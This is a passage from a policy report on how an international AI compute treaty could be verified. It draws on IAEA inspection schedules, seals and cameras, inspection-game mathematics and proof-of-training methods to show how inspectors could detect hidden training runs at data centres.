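Inspectors can visit less often if the operator holds material for longer between visits. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) compares four schedules for a uranium enrichment plant, each meant to give a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Six visits a year required the operator to hold cylinders for 32 days, while 18 visits required only 11. In all four schedules, the number of visits times the holding time in days was about 200. The paper favors 10 to 14 visits,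 since operators dislike leaving cylinders idle and the IAEA dislikes extra trips. A data center operator would have less reason to object to a long holding time, because it could keep using a chip while storing the records of what the chip had done.

The second nuclear case is limited-frequency unannounced access, used in the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium. The operator could secretly make highly enriched uranium there, but the halls also contain sensitive technology. In 1983, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the inspectorates that inspectors could enter within two hours of asking, typically 4 to 12 times a year at plants up to a certain size. Inspectors look at the equipment, measure radiation, check seals and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

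An operator would probably need more than two hours to undo major changes to a plant's pipework, and traces of uranium could still reveal what the operator had done. At a data center, two hours would be enough to stop a banned training run and delete its files. Short-notice access would therefore be better at exposing missing chips or forbidden wiring than at exposing forbidden software.

### What inspectors would check at a data center

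Inspectors would first check the chips against the register by counting them and matching serial numbers. Many of these numbers could be read both on the chip's surface and through software, so a mismatch would be suspicious. If the operator didn't want foreigners in the building, it could send selected servers to a neutral site after removing the storage drives.

Operators could try to cheat a count by lending chips to one another. The IAEA guards against this with nuclear material by inspecting several plants at once or within a short period, so that the same material can't be counted twice. A compute inspectorate could do the same with data centers.

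Inspectors could also trace the cables to see whether the chips form larger clusters than the treaty allows. Their findings would only apply to the day of the visit, because technicians could restore the permitted wiring beforehand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using the IAEA's design checks to compare the building with its plans, which might expose hidden rooms with undeclared chips.

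Inspectors would have to read logs and question staff to find out what the chips had been doing. The logs would supply the job records for compute accounting. Inspectors could choose some jobs to examine in detail and separately ask engineers what those jobs were for. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, partly because they can be used to test many kinds of claims, including claims about projects that appear in no log.

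### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Suppose the operator of the reference site has removed 1,000 of its 100,000 chips (1 percent) and put dummies in their place. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one dummy. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling traffic records.

The IAEA's formula for sample size gives the same answer. For a site with *N* chips, of which *D* are dummies, and an acceptable chance *β* of missing them all:

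sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

With *N* = 100,000, *D* = 1,000 and *β* = 0.05, the formula gives a sample of 300 chips. At a site a tenth as large, also with 1 percent dummies, it gives 296, so the size of the site hardly matters when the share of dummies is the same. The number of dummies matters much more. To have the same chance of finding at least one dummy among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,950 chips if there were 100 dummies, and about 25,900 if there were 10.

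These figures assume that inspectors recognize every dummy they examine. If they recognize only half, the detection probability for the sample of 300 falls from 95 to 78 percent. If the dummies pass every test, the probability is zero however many chips the inspectors examine. An empty casing would be easy to spot. A slower chip with a copied label would require a speed test or a cryptographic check, and a genuine chip with altered control software might require laboratory work.

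Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, after they arrive. If the operator knew in advance which racks they would open, it could put the dummies elsewhere.

### How long does the evidence last?

A training run leaves several kinds of evidence, and the operator controls most of them.

| Evidence | Who controls it | How easy it is to erase or falsify | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
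| Scheduler logs, which list the jobs assigned to each chip | Operator | Takes minutes, unless a copy or hash has left the site | Time, duration and chips used; the job's description may be false |
| Power records | Operator, and the electricity supplier for the whole site | Easy for the operator's own meters; harder for the supplier's, unless the state orders it | When the site was busy, but usually not with what |
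| Saved weights (the model's parameters) | Operator | Takes minutes, though hidden copies may survive | That a model exists; with code and data, how someone trained it |
| Training data | Operator, and often outside sources | Easy to delete, sometimes possible to obtain again | What a model may have learned, but not that anyone trained on it |
| Chip counters, such as total energy used | Operator, through the chip maker's software | Many reset when the machine restarts | How hard a chip worked, but not why |
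| Billing records | Cloud company, customers and suppliers | Several parties must falsify matching records | Who paid for how much computing; little if a company used its own chips |
| Staff memory | Each employee | Nobody can delete it, but it fades, and employers can threaten or coach staff | The purpose of a job and the existence of secret projects |

The most revealing records of a training run are also among the easiest to delete. Inspectors could rerun part of the training if they had the weights, data and code, but one engineer with the right permissions could erase all three. Electricity bills might last for years but would reveal much less.

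How much persistence helps depends on how often inspectors come. If they visit at random, at an average rate of *λ* visits a year, and the evidence lasts for *τ* years, then:

chance that a visit falls in time = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The term e^(−λτ) is the chance that nobody visits before the evidence disappears. With four visits a year, an inspector has a 28 percent chance of arriving in time if the evidence lasts 30 days, and a 98 percent chance if it lasts a year.

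| Evidence lasts | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 63% |
| 30 days | 28% | 63% | 99% |
| 90 days | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 year | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Only the product of *λ* and *τ* matters, so keeping evidence three times as long helps as much as tripling the number of visits. (Visits needn't follow this random pattern, and the best timing is a separate problem.) In one example, Boyer and colleagues used a similar formula for a fixed number of visits. They assumed that an operator would need 19 days to make enough undeclared uranium for a bomb, and that inspectors could see the undeclared cylinders throughout that time. Thirteen random visits a year would then give about a 50 percent chance of catching the operator.

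The probability of detecting a violation is the chance that inspectors visit in time multiplied by the chance that they recognize the evidence. If they visit in time for 98 percent of violations but recognize disguised training in only half of cases, they will detect 49 percent of violations. More visits or longer storage can't raise that above 50 percent if a disguise that fools inspectors once fools them every time.

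### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) contains the best-known proposal for preserving evidence of training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The proposal relies on the need for a chip to hold part of a model's weights in memory while training it. Those weights depend on the training data, the settings and every earlier step, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the run.

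The chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy and either store the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectorate trusts. The timing must be random because an operator who could predict it would load harmless weights just beforehand.

Later, inspectors would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which lists the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun a few segments of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the checkpoints. They would accept small differences, because repeating a training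 run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. If the transcript passed, they could calculate the run's total FLOP from it.

Snapshots would let an inspector discover a run that ended long before the visit. Suppose the whole reference site trains a banned model for 14 hours, reaching twice the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, almost 3 percent of the chips would record the model in the last seven hours, after it had passed the ceiling. An inspector who checked a random sample of about 100 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these, even months later, if the operator had not tampered with the hashes.

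A slow run on a few chips would be much harder to find. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over a year would need only 32 H100s at peak speed. Shavit's formula implies that inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100s would need to sample about 7,600 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. Shavit calculates that 60 to 80 samples a year would be enough for a run of about 10^26 FLOP. The scheme is therefore better suited to a high ceiling than to the low one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

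Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. A state with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its software, so inspectors would have to rely on finding physical damage. The software also cannot easily distinguish training from other work such as climate modeling, so some chips might have to be exempt. The hardest problem was showing that a transcript is genuine without repeating the entire run.

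### Proof of training data and its successors

Shavit hoped to adapt proof-of-learning, a method from 2021 for showing who trained a model. The owner produces a transcript, and a checker reruns selected segments. By 2022, other researchers had found ways to forge transcripts that passed this check. Under a treaty, the forger would also be more determined, since a state might be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the original run.

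*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed stronger tests, called proof of training data. The trainer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single item would change both, so a forger couldn't easily design a false dataset that led to the same model.

Their other main test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. A checker can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the trainer claims to have just used. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using 1 percent of the data, and estimated that the new tests would take 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. The tests detected transcripts that joined two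 different runs and others with invented checkpoints.

The memory test didn't detect data that the trainer secretly added, even when Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more data to one segment, because a checker can't test for data it doesn't know about. The extra training caused a suspiciously large change in the weights, and rerunning the segment revealed the mismatch. But a modest addition to a few segments could escape both checks. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance.

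Later work has closed some of these gaps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) confirmed that the 2023 memory test can't reliably detect added data. They built a system that records a compact fingerprint of the model, its data and the training software's internal state at every step, and reruns a random 1 percent of the steps. In their tests, it detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty whenever the change was large enough to corrupt the model. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it lengthened training by at most 19 percent.

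That result suggests that a cooperative operator could certify a training run with tolerable overhead, although the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. It would be less reassuring against a hostile state, because Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify the protected program that signs the records. A government with good hackers might be able to.

*PoTS* (2025) proposes checking individual training steps during a run to catch hidden tampering with the model early. This would shorten detection time, but an inspectorate that used it would be monitoring the run continuously.

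Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could in principle prove that it had followed the rules without showing inspectors its model or data, but these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove.

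Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves how well the model performs on them. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof doesn't cover how the trainer produced the model, so it can't show how many FLOP the training used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with a limited form of fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that the method can work even for the largest runs. They note that existing rules based on training compute still rely on developers' own reports.

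An operator could present valid proofs for every training run it declares and still hide another. Shavit's snapshots address this by requiring the operator to account for whatever is in the chips' memory. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, from 2026, proposes a method meant to show directly that no large training run took place. The method relies on a property that inference naturally has and large-scale training lacks, so operators could continue inference without revealing confidential information.

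### When can records replace frequent visits?

Mandatory record-keeping can replace frequent visits if late detection is acceptable. If inspectors come at random four times a year, they will arrive on average three months after a run has ended. That may be soon enough for deterrence or a later response, but a treaty that depends on stopping training in progress would still need continuous monitoring.

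The operator must also be unable to rewrite the records. A log that stays on the operator's disks is only as reliable as the operator. One remedy, based on the mailbox, is for the operator to send the inspectorate a hash of each day's log before knowing whether anyone will check it. Cankaya's network taps offer stronger protection because the inspectorate's own equipment makes the hashes, and the operator can't leave anything out of the traffic that equipment records.

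A daily hash of the operator's records lets inspectors detect later changes, but not entries that were false when written. The records must also cover every chip at all hours, and inspectors would have to check enough jobs that an operator who makes a false entry risks being caught.

In the formula for persistence, the product of *λ* and *τ* must be about three for a random visit to have a 95 percent chance of happening before the records are deleted. Operators should therefore keep records for about three times the average interval between visits, or nine months if there are four visits a year. Hashes and logs take up little space, but a single checkpoint of a large model can fill several terabytes. A treaty might require operators to keep every log but only some of the checkpoints, which the inspectorate would choose at random.

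Companies routinely delete data to save space or protect their users, so a treaty can't treat all deletion as a violation. But without any rule on deletion, an operator whose disks were empty could say it was routine. A treaty could instead list the records that operators must keep and for how long, and make deleting them early a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what a missing file contained. Shavit compares this to financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

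The rule works only if evidence outside the operator's control shows that the record existed. If the inspectorate holds a hash and the operator can't supply the matching file, inspectors know that a record is missing and when it was made. They still have to consider a failed disk or an honest mistake, but these explanations would be less plausible if the operator kept a second copy. If no hash left the site, an operator could delete the log, the weights and the data together, and inspectors might never learn that they had existed.

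## When should a limited number of visits take place?

An inspectorate that can make only a few visits a year has to choose their dates, while the operator can choose when to violate the treaty. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s. To solve a game, they look for a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In most inspection games the inspectors' strategy involves chance, because the operator could exploit a predictable one.

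### Saving visits for later

In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analyzed a game in which inspectors spread *m* visits over a larger number of periods, *n*. The operator violates at most once. It sees every visit, so it always knows how many are left. A visit catches the violation only if both happen in the same period, so no evidence lasts into later periods. The operator gains 1 if it succeeds, loses 1 if inspectors catch it and gets 0 if it complies. The inspectors lose whatever the operator gains.

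With two periods and one visit, the operator's payoffs are:

| | Operator violates in period 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Inspectors save the visit for period 2 | 1 | 0 |

An operator that waits until period 2 can violate the treaty safely if the inspectors have already used their visit. If they have saved it, the operator complies and gains nothing.

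Suppose the inspectors visit in period 1 with probability *p*. An operator that violates at once can expect −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, and one that waits can expect p. The inspectors want the larger of these numbers to be as small as possible, so they make the two equal:

1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

The operator's expected payoff is then 1/3 whatever it does. If the inspectors instead tossed a coin to choose the period, the operator would wait and its expected payoff would be 1/2. The inspectors should favor the second period because an early visit leaves the rest of the game uninspected.

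Longer games can be solved backwards from the end. Let *V(n, m)* be the operator's expected payoff with *n* periods and *m* visits left, and let *b* be the penalty for getting caught. The inspectors again choose *p* so that violating now and waiting are equally attractive:

1 − (1 + b)p = p × V(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) × V(n−1, m)

V is 1 if no visits are left and 0 if there are enough for every remaining period. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution, in which C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*:

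V(n, m) = C(n−1, m) ÷ S(n, m)

p = S(n−1, m−1) ÷ S(n, m)

S(n, m) = the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m

With four visits in 12 months and a penalty of 1, the operator's expected payoff is 0.42, and the inspectors should visit in the first month with a probability of 29 percent. If the penalty is ten times as large, the payoff falls to 0.01 and the probability to 9 percent. A harsh penalty gives the inspectors more reason to save visits, because each remaining visit deters the operator. But the payoff never reaches zero, because the operator can always wait to see if the inspectors use up their visits early.

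Von Stengel also models an operator who can violate the treaty several times, with a different reward each time. The inspectors' best strategy is the same however many violations the operator plans, as long as the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to what the operator would have gained from it. This helps inspectors because they don't know what they have already missed.

### How a secret date shortens the delay

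In Dresher's game, an inspection that comes one period late has no value. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) studied a game in which the loss instead grows with the time a violation goes undetected. In the simplest version, inspectors make one visit during the year and a final check at the end, and either will reveal any violation already under way. The operator chooses when to start the violation and does not observe the visit.

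If the operator knows the date of the visit, the best time for inspectors to come is midyear. The operator can start a violation on January 1 or just after the visit, and either way it lasts six months.

The inspectors can do better by choosing a secret date at random. Let *t* be the fraction of the year that has passed. In Diamond's solution, they draw the date with probability density 1/(1 − t), from t = 0 to t = 1 − 1/e, where *e* is about 2.718. The visit then falls between January 1 and mid-August, and the last day of that window is 2.7 times as likely as the first.

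To see why this works, consider a violation that starts at time *t* within the window. Without a visit, it would last until the final check, a delay of 1 − t. A visit at a later time *s* shortens the delay by 1 − s. Since the density at that moment is 1/(1 − s), the saving multiplied by the density is exactly 1. Each remaining day of the window therefore shortens the expected delay by one day. The window closes at 1 − 1/e, so:

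expected delay = (1 − t) − (1 − 1/e − t) = 1/e

Whenever the operator starts within the window, it can expect about 4.4 months (1/e of a year) before detection. If it starts later, the final check is less than 4.4 months away. The inspectors don't come after mid-August because a later visit would save too little time.

No other way of choosing the date can guarantee a shorter average delay, because the operator can start on January 1 with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time, chosen so that the probability that it has started by time *t* is 1/(e(1 − t)). The expected delay is then 4.4 months for any visit date in the window, and longer for a later one.

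Keeping the date of a single interim visit secret shortens the expected delay in detecting a violation by 1.6 months. With two interim visits, secrecy shortens it from four months to 2.6.

### When the operator sees the inspectors leave

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, applied such games to two nuclear facilities in Lingen, Germany: a hall that stores used reactor fuel in sealed casks and a plant that makes new fuel. The IAEA was planning to replace some of its routine inspections with one or two unannounced ones a year. Its inspectors could come at any time or join the European inspectors, who visited the hall every three months and the plant about every two months.

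The table gives the expected delay for inspectors who never overlook a violation.

| Facility and possible dates | What the operator does | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage hall, every three months | Chooses its starting date in advance | 5.5 months | 4.0 months |
| Fuel plant, every two months | Chooses its starting date in advance | 5.1 months | 3.5 months |
| Either, any time | Chooses its starting date in advance | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |
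| Either, on any of these dates | Decides after each visit whether to start | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |

In the last row, random timing doesn't help if the inspectors can space their visits evenly. An operator that sees the year's only visit can start right afterward, knowing that nobody will return before the final check. An early visit gives that operator more time, while a late visit gives more time to one that started on January 1. The best date is therefore midyear again, and the inspectors may as well announce it. Random timing does help with two visits to the storage hall if they must fall on the quarterly dates, because no two of those three dates divide the year into equal thirds. An operator that knew which two dates the inspectors had chosen could count on six undetected months. Choosing the pair at random, with each pair equally likely, cuts the average to four.

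If inspectorates can't agree on whether an operator will react to visits, Avenhaus and Krieger advise them to plan as if it will. They acknowledge that their conclusion that inspectors can announce inspections may seem surprising after a long study of unannounced ones.

The cautious assumption seems right for a data center. A state that diverts nuclear material may have to prepare equipment for a particular date, but a data center operator could start a training run minutes after the inspectors leave. The operator would also be unlikely to miss a team counting chips. The saving of 1.6 months is therefore more plausible for checks that the operator can't see, such as the inspectorate's reviews of records it already holds.

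Avenhaus and Krieger's results for one to three visits also show how much depends on the quality of each visit. If the operator reacts, and inspectors can come at any time, then:

expected delay in years = 1 ÷ (1 + number of visits × chance that a visit detects the violation)

Two visits that each detect 39 percent of violations are therefore as good as one that detects 78 percent. In the storage hall, an inspector might have two hours to check seals, at five minutes each. The inspector could then check 24 of 100 casks, which gives a 24 percent chance of finding a single broken seal. One such visit gives an expected delay of 9.7 months. Secret random timing would reduce this only to 9.4 months, even if the operator didn't notice the visit. Checking twice as many seals would reduce the delay far more.

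### Mistakes and deadlines

Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002) extends Diamond's game with one visit to allow for inspectors who miss a violation or raise a false alarm. By their formula, a 20 percent chance of a miss lengthens the expected delay from 4.4 to 5.4 months. Adding a 10 percent chance of a false alarm lengthens it by only about two more days. A false alarm helps the operator by revealing that the year's only visit has taken place, so the operator can start a violation at once.

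Inspectorates can also ignore false alarms when choosing dates if the operator sees every visit, although settling the alarms may still be costly. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) reached this conclusion for two visits a year in a sequel also called *Unannounced Interim Inspections*. They also found that inspectors do equally well whether they fix both dates at the start of the year or choose the second after the first visit, so an inspectorate can plan its travel a year ahead.

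A deadline changes the best dates for visits more than false alarms do. *Timely Inspection and Deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) studies games in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time to meet the agreement's aims. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) show the effect of a deadline for one visit to the storage hall on one of three possible dates. If the inspectors want the shortest average delay before detection, they should visit after three months with probability 1/3, six months with probability 1/2 and nine months with probability 1/6. If they only need to detect the violation within three months, each date should have probability 1/3, because finding it sooner has no extra value.

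In the game with a deadline, the inspectors catch the operator in time with probability 1/3. Compliance is then the better choice only if the penalty is more than twice the gain from a successful violation.

### Announcing the odds

Inspectors can announce how they will choose visit dates without revealing the dates. For example, they might say that they will draw lots each month, with a one-in-three chance of a visit. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It can deter violations if the operator believes that the inspectors will follow the draw.

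Michael Maschler introduced the idea in 1966, and von Stengel extended it to repeated violations. A modified version of Dresher's two-period game shows how it works. In this version, catching a violation is also bad for the inspectors, because the agreement has failed to prevent it. We assume that this is half as bad for them as missing a violation.

Without an announcement, the operator violates in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspectors' expected loss is also 2/3. If the inspectors announce and commit to a probability of 1/3 of visiting in period 1, the operator does no better by violating then than by waiting. A slightly higher probability would make waiting strictly better. The inspectors' expected loss falls to 1/3, the probability that they use their visit in period 1 and the operator violates in period 2.

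The commitment is necessary because the inspectors would be tempted to break it. If they were sure that the operator would comply in period 1, they would rather save the visit for later. An operator that expected this would violate immediately. A public draw that both sides can check would remove the temptation, but the result would have to stay secret until the inspectors arrived.

In von Stengel's game, the operator complies only until the inspectors run out of visits. An inspectorate could avoid this by not fixing the total number of visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an average frequency and a public method of randomization. If the chance of a visit were the same every day, an operator that had just been inspected could not assume that another visit was less likely.

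In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that announcing the procedure also leads to compliance when false alarms are possible, under assumptions they consider reasonable. All such models require a large enough penalty. In Avenhaus and Krieger's 2010 study, a violation earns the operator a steady income until inspectors detect it, and the operator then pays a penalty. To deter the operator, the penalty must be worth at least six months of that income if there is one visit at a known midyear date, but only 4.4 months if the visit is at a secret random date that the operator can't observe.

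### What randomness buys at the reference site

Random visits are most useful against violations that would just fit between scheduled ones. If inspectors came to the reference site on the same day each month, the operator could fit a 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP between two visits. If they instead drew lots each day to decide whether to visit, and averaged 12 visits a year, there would be about a 60 percent chance of a visit during the run.

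Random timing wouldn't reduce the average time until the next visit, which would still be a month for an operator that started a run just after the last one. About one gap in 20 would exceed three months. Random visits would therefore be better suited to a treaty that aimed to deter such runs than to one that needed a firm limit on how long a run could go unseen.

For a seven-hour run of 10^24 FLOP, no affordable schedule of visits would be enough. A year contains 1,251 separate seven-hour windows, and the operator can pick one at random. Each surprise arrival falls in only one window, so however inspectors choose their dates, their chance of interrupting the run is at most the number of visits divided by 1,251. Random weekly visits give a 4 percent chance, which is therefore about the best that 52 visits can achieve. Inspectors would need at least 626 visits a year, or about 12 a week, for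 an even chance.

Deterring a prohibited run takes fewer visits than interrupting one, but a single short run would still be difficult to deter. If the run left no evidence, weekly visits would deter it only if the penalty were more than 23 times the gain. Records that outlast the run would improve the odds of detecting it.

A project that needs many runs is more likely to be caught. If inspectors visited once a week at random times and always recognized a banned run in progress, they would have about a 35 percent chance of catching at least one of ten seven-hour runs and about a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 100. Infrequent visits might therefore deter a long secret research program, even though they would probably miss a single run.

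### When the assumptions fail

The best schedule depends heavily on details that negotiators may not know. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2018) sorts game-theory models of inspections by the inspectors' goal, the possible dates, how each side plans and whether inspectors make errors. The combinations give about 64 models, and the best strategy can differ between them.

Some results hold even if the operator is irrational. Diamond's random date keeps the expected delay to 4.4 months or less whenever a violation starts, so a bad choice by the operator can only shorten it. Deterrence is less reliable because it depends on what the operator believes. A government that thinks its disguise is perfect, or doubts that anyone will impose the penalty, may violate the treaty even when the model predicts compliance.

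The payoffs are also uncertain. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) mostly measured success by detection time because nobody had estimated what nuclear operators would gain or lose from a violation. Estimates for AI would probably be even less reliable, since developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. If a government believed that one training run would give it a lasting military lead, perhaps no penalty would deter it. Von Stengel's result for repeated violations also requires the penalty to match the gain, which would be difficult if the inspectorate couldn't estimate the gain.

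Most of the games concern a single site, but a state can choose where to violate as well as when. Germany had 16 storage halls for used fuel, which were due to receive a total of four unannounced visits a year. With three possible dates at each hall and no more than two visits to any one hall, Avenhaus and Krieger counted 193,860 ways to arrange the visits. They solved only a simplified version with two halls and two visits.

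Finally, a surprise visit has to remain secret until the inspectors arrive. Foreign inspectors may need visas and usually land at an airport that the host state controls, so officials could warn the operator. Inspectors who lived near the site would give less warning, though the host state could still watch them.

The IAEA's plan for the German storage halls dealt with warning in another way, by having cameras record the hall during the 24 hours between notice and inspection. The inspectors would review the footage when they arrived. Cameras at a data center could similarly protect a count of chips by showing whether anyone had moved servers after the notice, but they would not show an operator stopping a training run from a keyboard outside their view.

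## How do seals and cameras preserve the record between visits?

Cameras that film a hall for a day before an inspection could also film it during the months between inspections. If inspectors also seal the doors and containers, a count they make on one visit can still be valid on the next. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning an uninterrupted, authentic record that an item has not changed since inspectors last verified it.

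Inspectors measure an item, enclose it so that nobody can reach it without leaving a trace, and then watch the enclosure. While the enclosure stays intact, the first measurement remains valid and nobody has to repeat it. In the IAEA's glossary, "containment" means the walls, containers or equipment that keep anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected, and "surveillance" means what inspectors observe in person and what their devices record. An article from Georgia Tech describes the result as a chain of verification over time, which ends when someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras.

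The method saves the most work when an item is hard to measure again. Inspectors can't easily measure used reactor fuel inside a closed storage cask, but they can check the cask's seal in a few minutes. They can also use seals to decide where to begin after a long absence. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi wanted inspectors to start any visit to Iran by checking whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

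Seals are also useful during a visit. Suppose ten inspectors count the chips at the reference site, spending 15 minutes on each 32-chip rack. The count would take about two working weeks, during which the operator could move chips from racks they had counted to racks they hadn't. A temporary seal on each counted rack would prevent double counting. Inspectors could also seal a suspicious rack until a specialist arrived, or seal their own instruments before leaving. The IAEA uses seals in all these ways with nuclear material.

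### What an inspector checks on a seal

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, door or rack, but does not stop them from opening it. Most seals have a loop that passes through a hasp or around a lid, and a body that locks the ends of the loop together. Passive seals have no electronics to monitor the loop, and inspectors use each one only once. Active seals are reusable and contain a battery-powered circuit that checks the loop continuously. Either kind can have a fiber-optic loop.

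| Seal | How it shows an opening | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, with a metal wire | Damage to the wire or body | The wire, the identity number, and body markings that should match the agency's record |
| Passive, with a fiber-optic loop | A change in the light that passes through the fibers | The same features, and the pattern of light where the design has one |
| Active, usually with a fiber-optic loop | An entry in the seal's log | The times of each opening and closing, and the cryptographic proof that the log is genuine |

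COBRA, an older IAEA design, is a passive seal that inspectors can identify by its fiber-optic loop. The cable contains many plastic fibers, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light passing through the rest forms a pattern of dots. The inspector photographs this pattern at installation and compares the photograph with the seal on later visits. Someone who replaced the seal would have to reproduce the pattern.

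The IAEA is replacing its main passive seal and its main electronic seal, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors had to send the old passive seal to headquarters for examination, so they left the site without knowing the result, but they can check the new one on the spot. By mid-2025, the new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and the agency had finished designing a wireless version.

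An intact seal proves little by itself, so the IAEA requires inspectors to examine the whole sealing system, including the enclosure and the way the seal is attached to it. If a technician could unscrew the hinges of a server cabinet, they could remove the chips without breaking the seal on its door. Server cabinets are also harder to enclose than fuel casks because they need openings for air and cables.

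A seal can make part of this examination unnecessary. Inspectors who seal a fuel cask to an immovable object don't have to lift the cask to check its underside. They could also seal a row of cabinets to the floor and to each other, so that nobody could reach the hidden sides without breaking a seal.

### Two devices with different weaknesses

A camera can record who opened a cabinet and what they took, but only if it has light and a clear view. A seal works in the dark but can't show what happened after the door opened. For items that are hard to verify again, the IAEA normally uses two such measures together, which it calls dual containment and surveillance. In the year to June 2025, it approved a dual system for a storage facility in Brazil.

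Suppose a seal fails to reveal 10 percent of secret openings and a camera fails to reveal 5 percent. If the failures are independent, only 0.5 percent of openings go undetected by both. But if 2 percent of openings involve something that defeats both devices, such as an inspector bribed by the operator, at least 2 percent will go undetected. Two cameras with the same power supply and software would therefore add less protection than a camera and a seal from different makers.

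The agency also has a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a defined area and can replace seals on individual casks. By the end of 2024, five facilities in four states had one. It would suit a hall that people seldom enter. In a working data center, technicians would cross the curtain many times a day, and inspectors would still need cameras to tell what each had done.

Cameras must also take pictures often enough to catch a violation. A fuel cask can weigh more than 100 tonnes and take hours to move, so a picture every few minutes may be enough. A technician can slide out a server in minutes, so a data center would need more frequent pictures, and people or software would need to review many more of them. The IAEA has authorized deep-learning software to review surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially reduces inspectors' review time.

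### How many seals and cameras the IAEA uses

The IAEA's summary for 2023 lists 26,000 seals verified, 1,376 cameras and 165 facilities that send data remotely. An agency video cited in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) put the 2025 totals at more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras.

An IAEA brochure on the American Nuclear Society's website lists 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities for 2018. Over the next five years, the number of cameras fell by 12 percent, while the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 20 percent.

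The IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. That averages roughly 20 seals and one camera per location, although the equipment is surely concentrated at the larger plants. A big data center would need far more. The reference site would need 3,500 seals, about a seventh of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. That assumes one seal for each of its 3,125 racks, with eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, plus 375 for doors, cable trays and spare parts.

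### How easily can someone defeat a seal?

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tried to defeat seals, which means opening them and then restoring or replacing them so that the usual inspection reveals nothing. In 1997 Johnston and Anthony Garcia reported that the team had defeated all 94 designs it tested, using quick, cheap and low-tech methods. The designs came from companies and the US government and included both passive and electronic seals. The team later extended the tests to more than 240 designs. One practiced person typically needed about a minute per seal, and the tools often cost a few dollars.

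Expensive seals weren't reliably more secure. But Johnston and Garcia thought small changes to many seals, or to how people used them, would make them much harder to defeat. The team also wanted inspectors to learn the most likely attacks on the particular seal they checked, and to handle examples of attacked seals.

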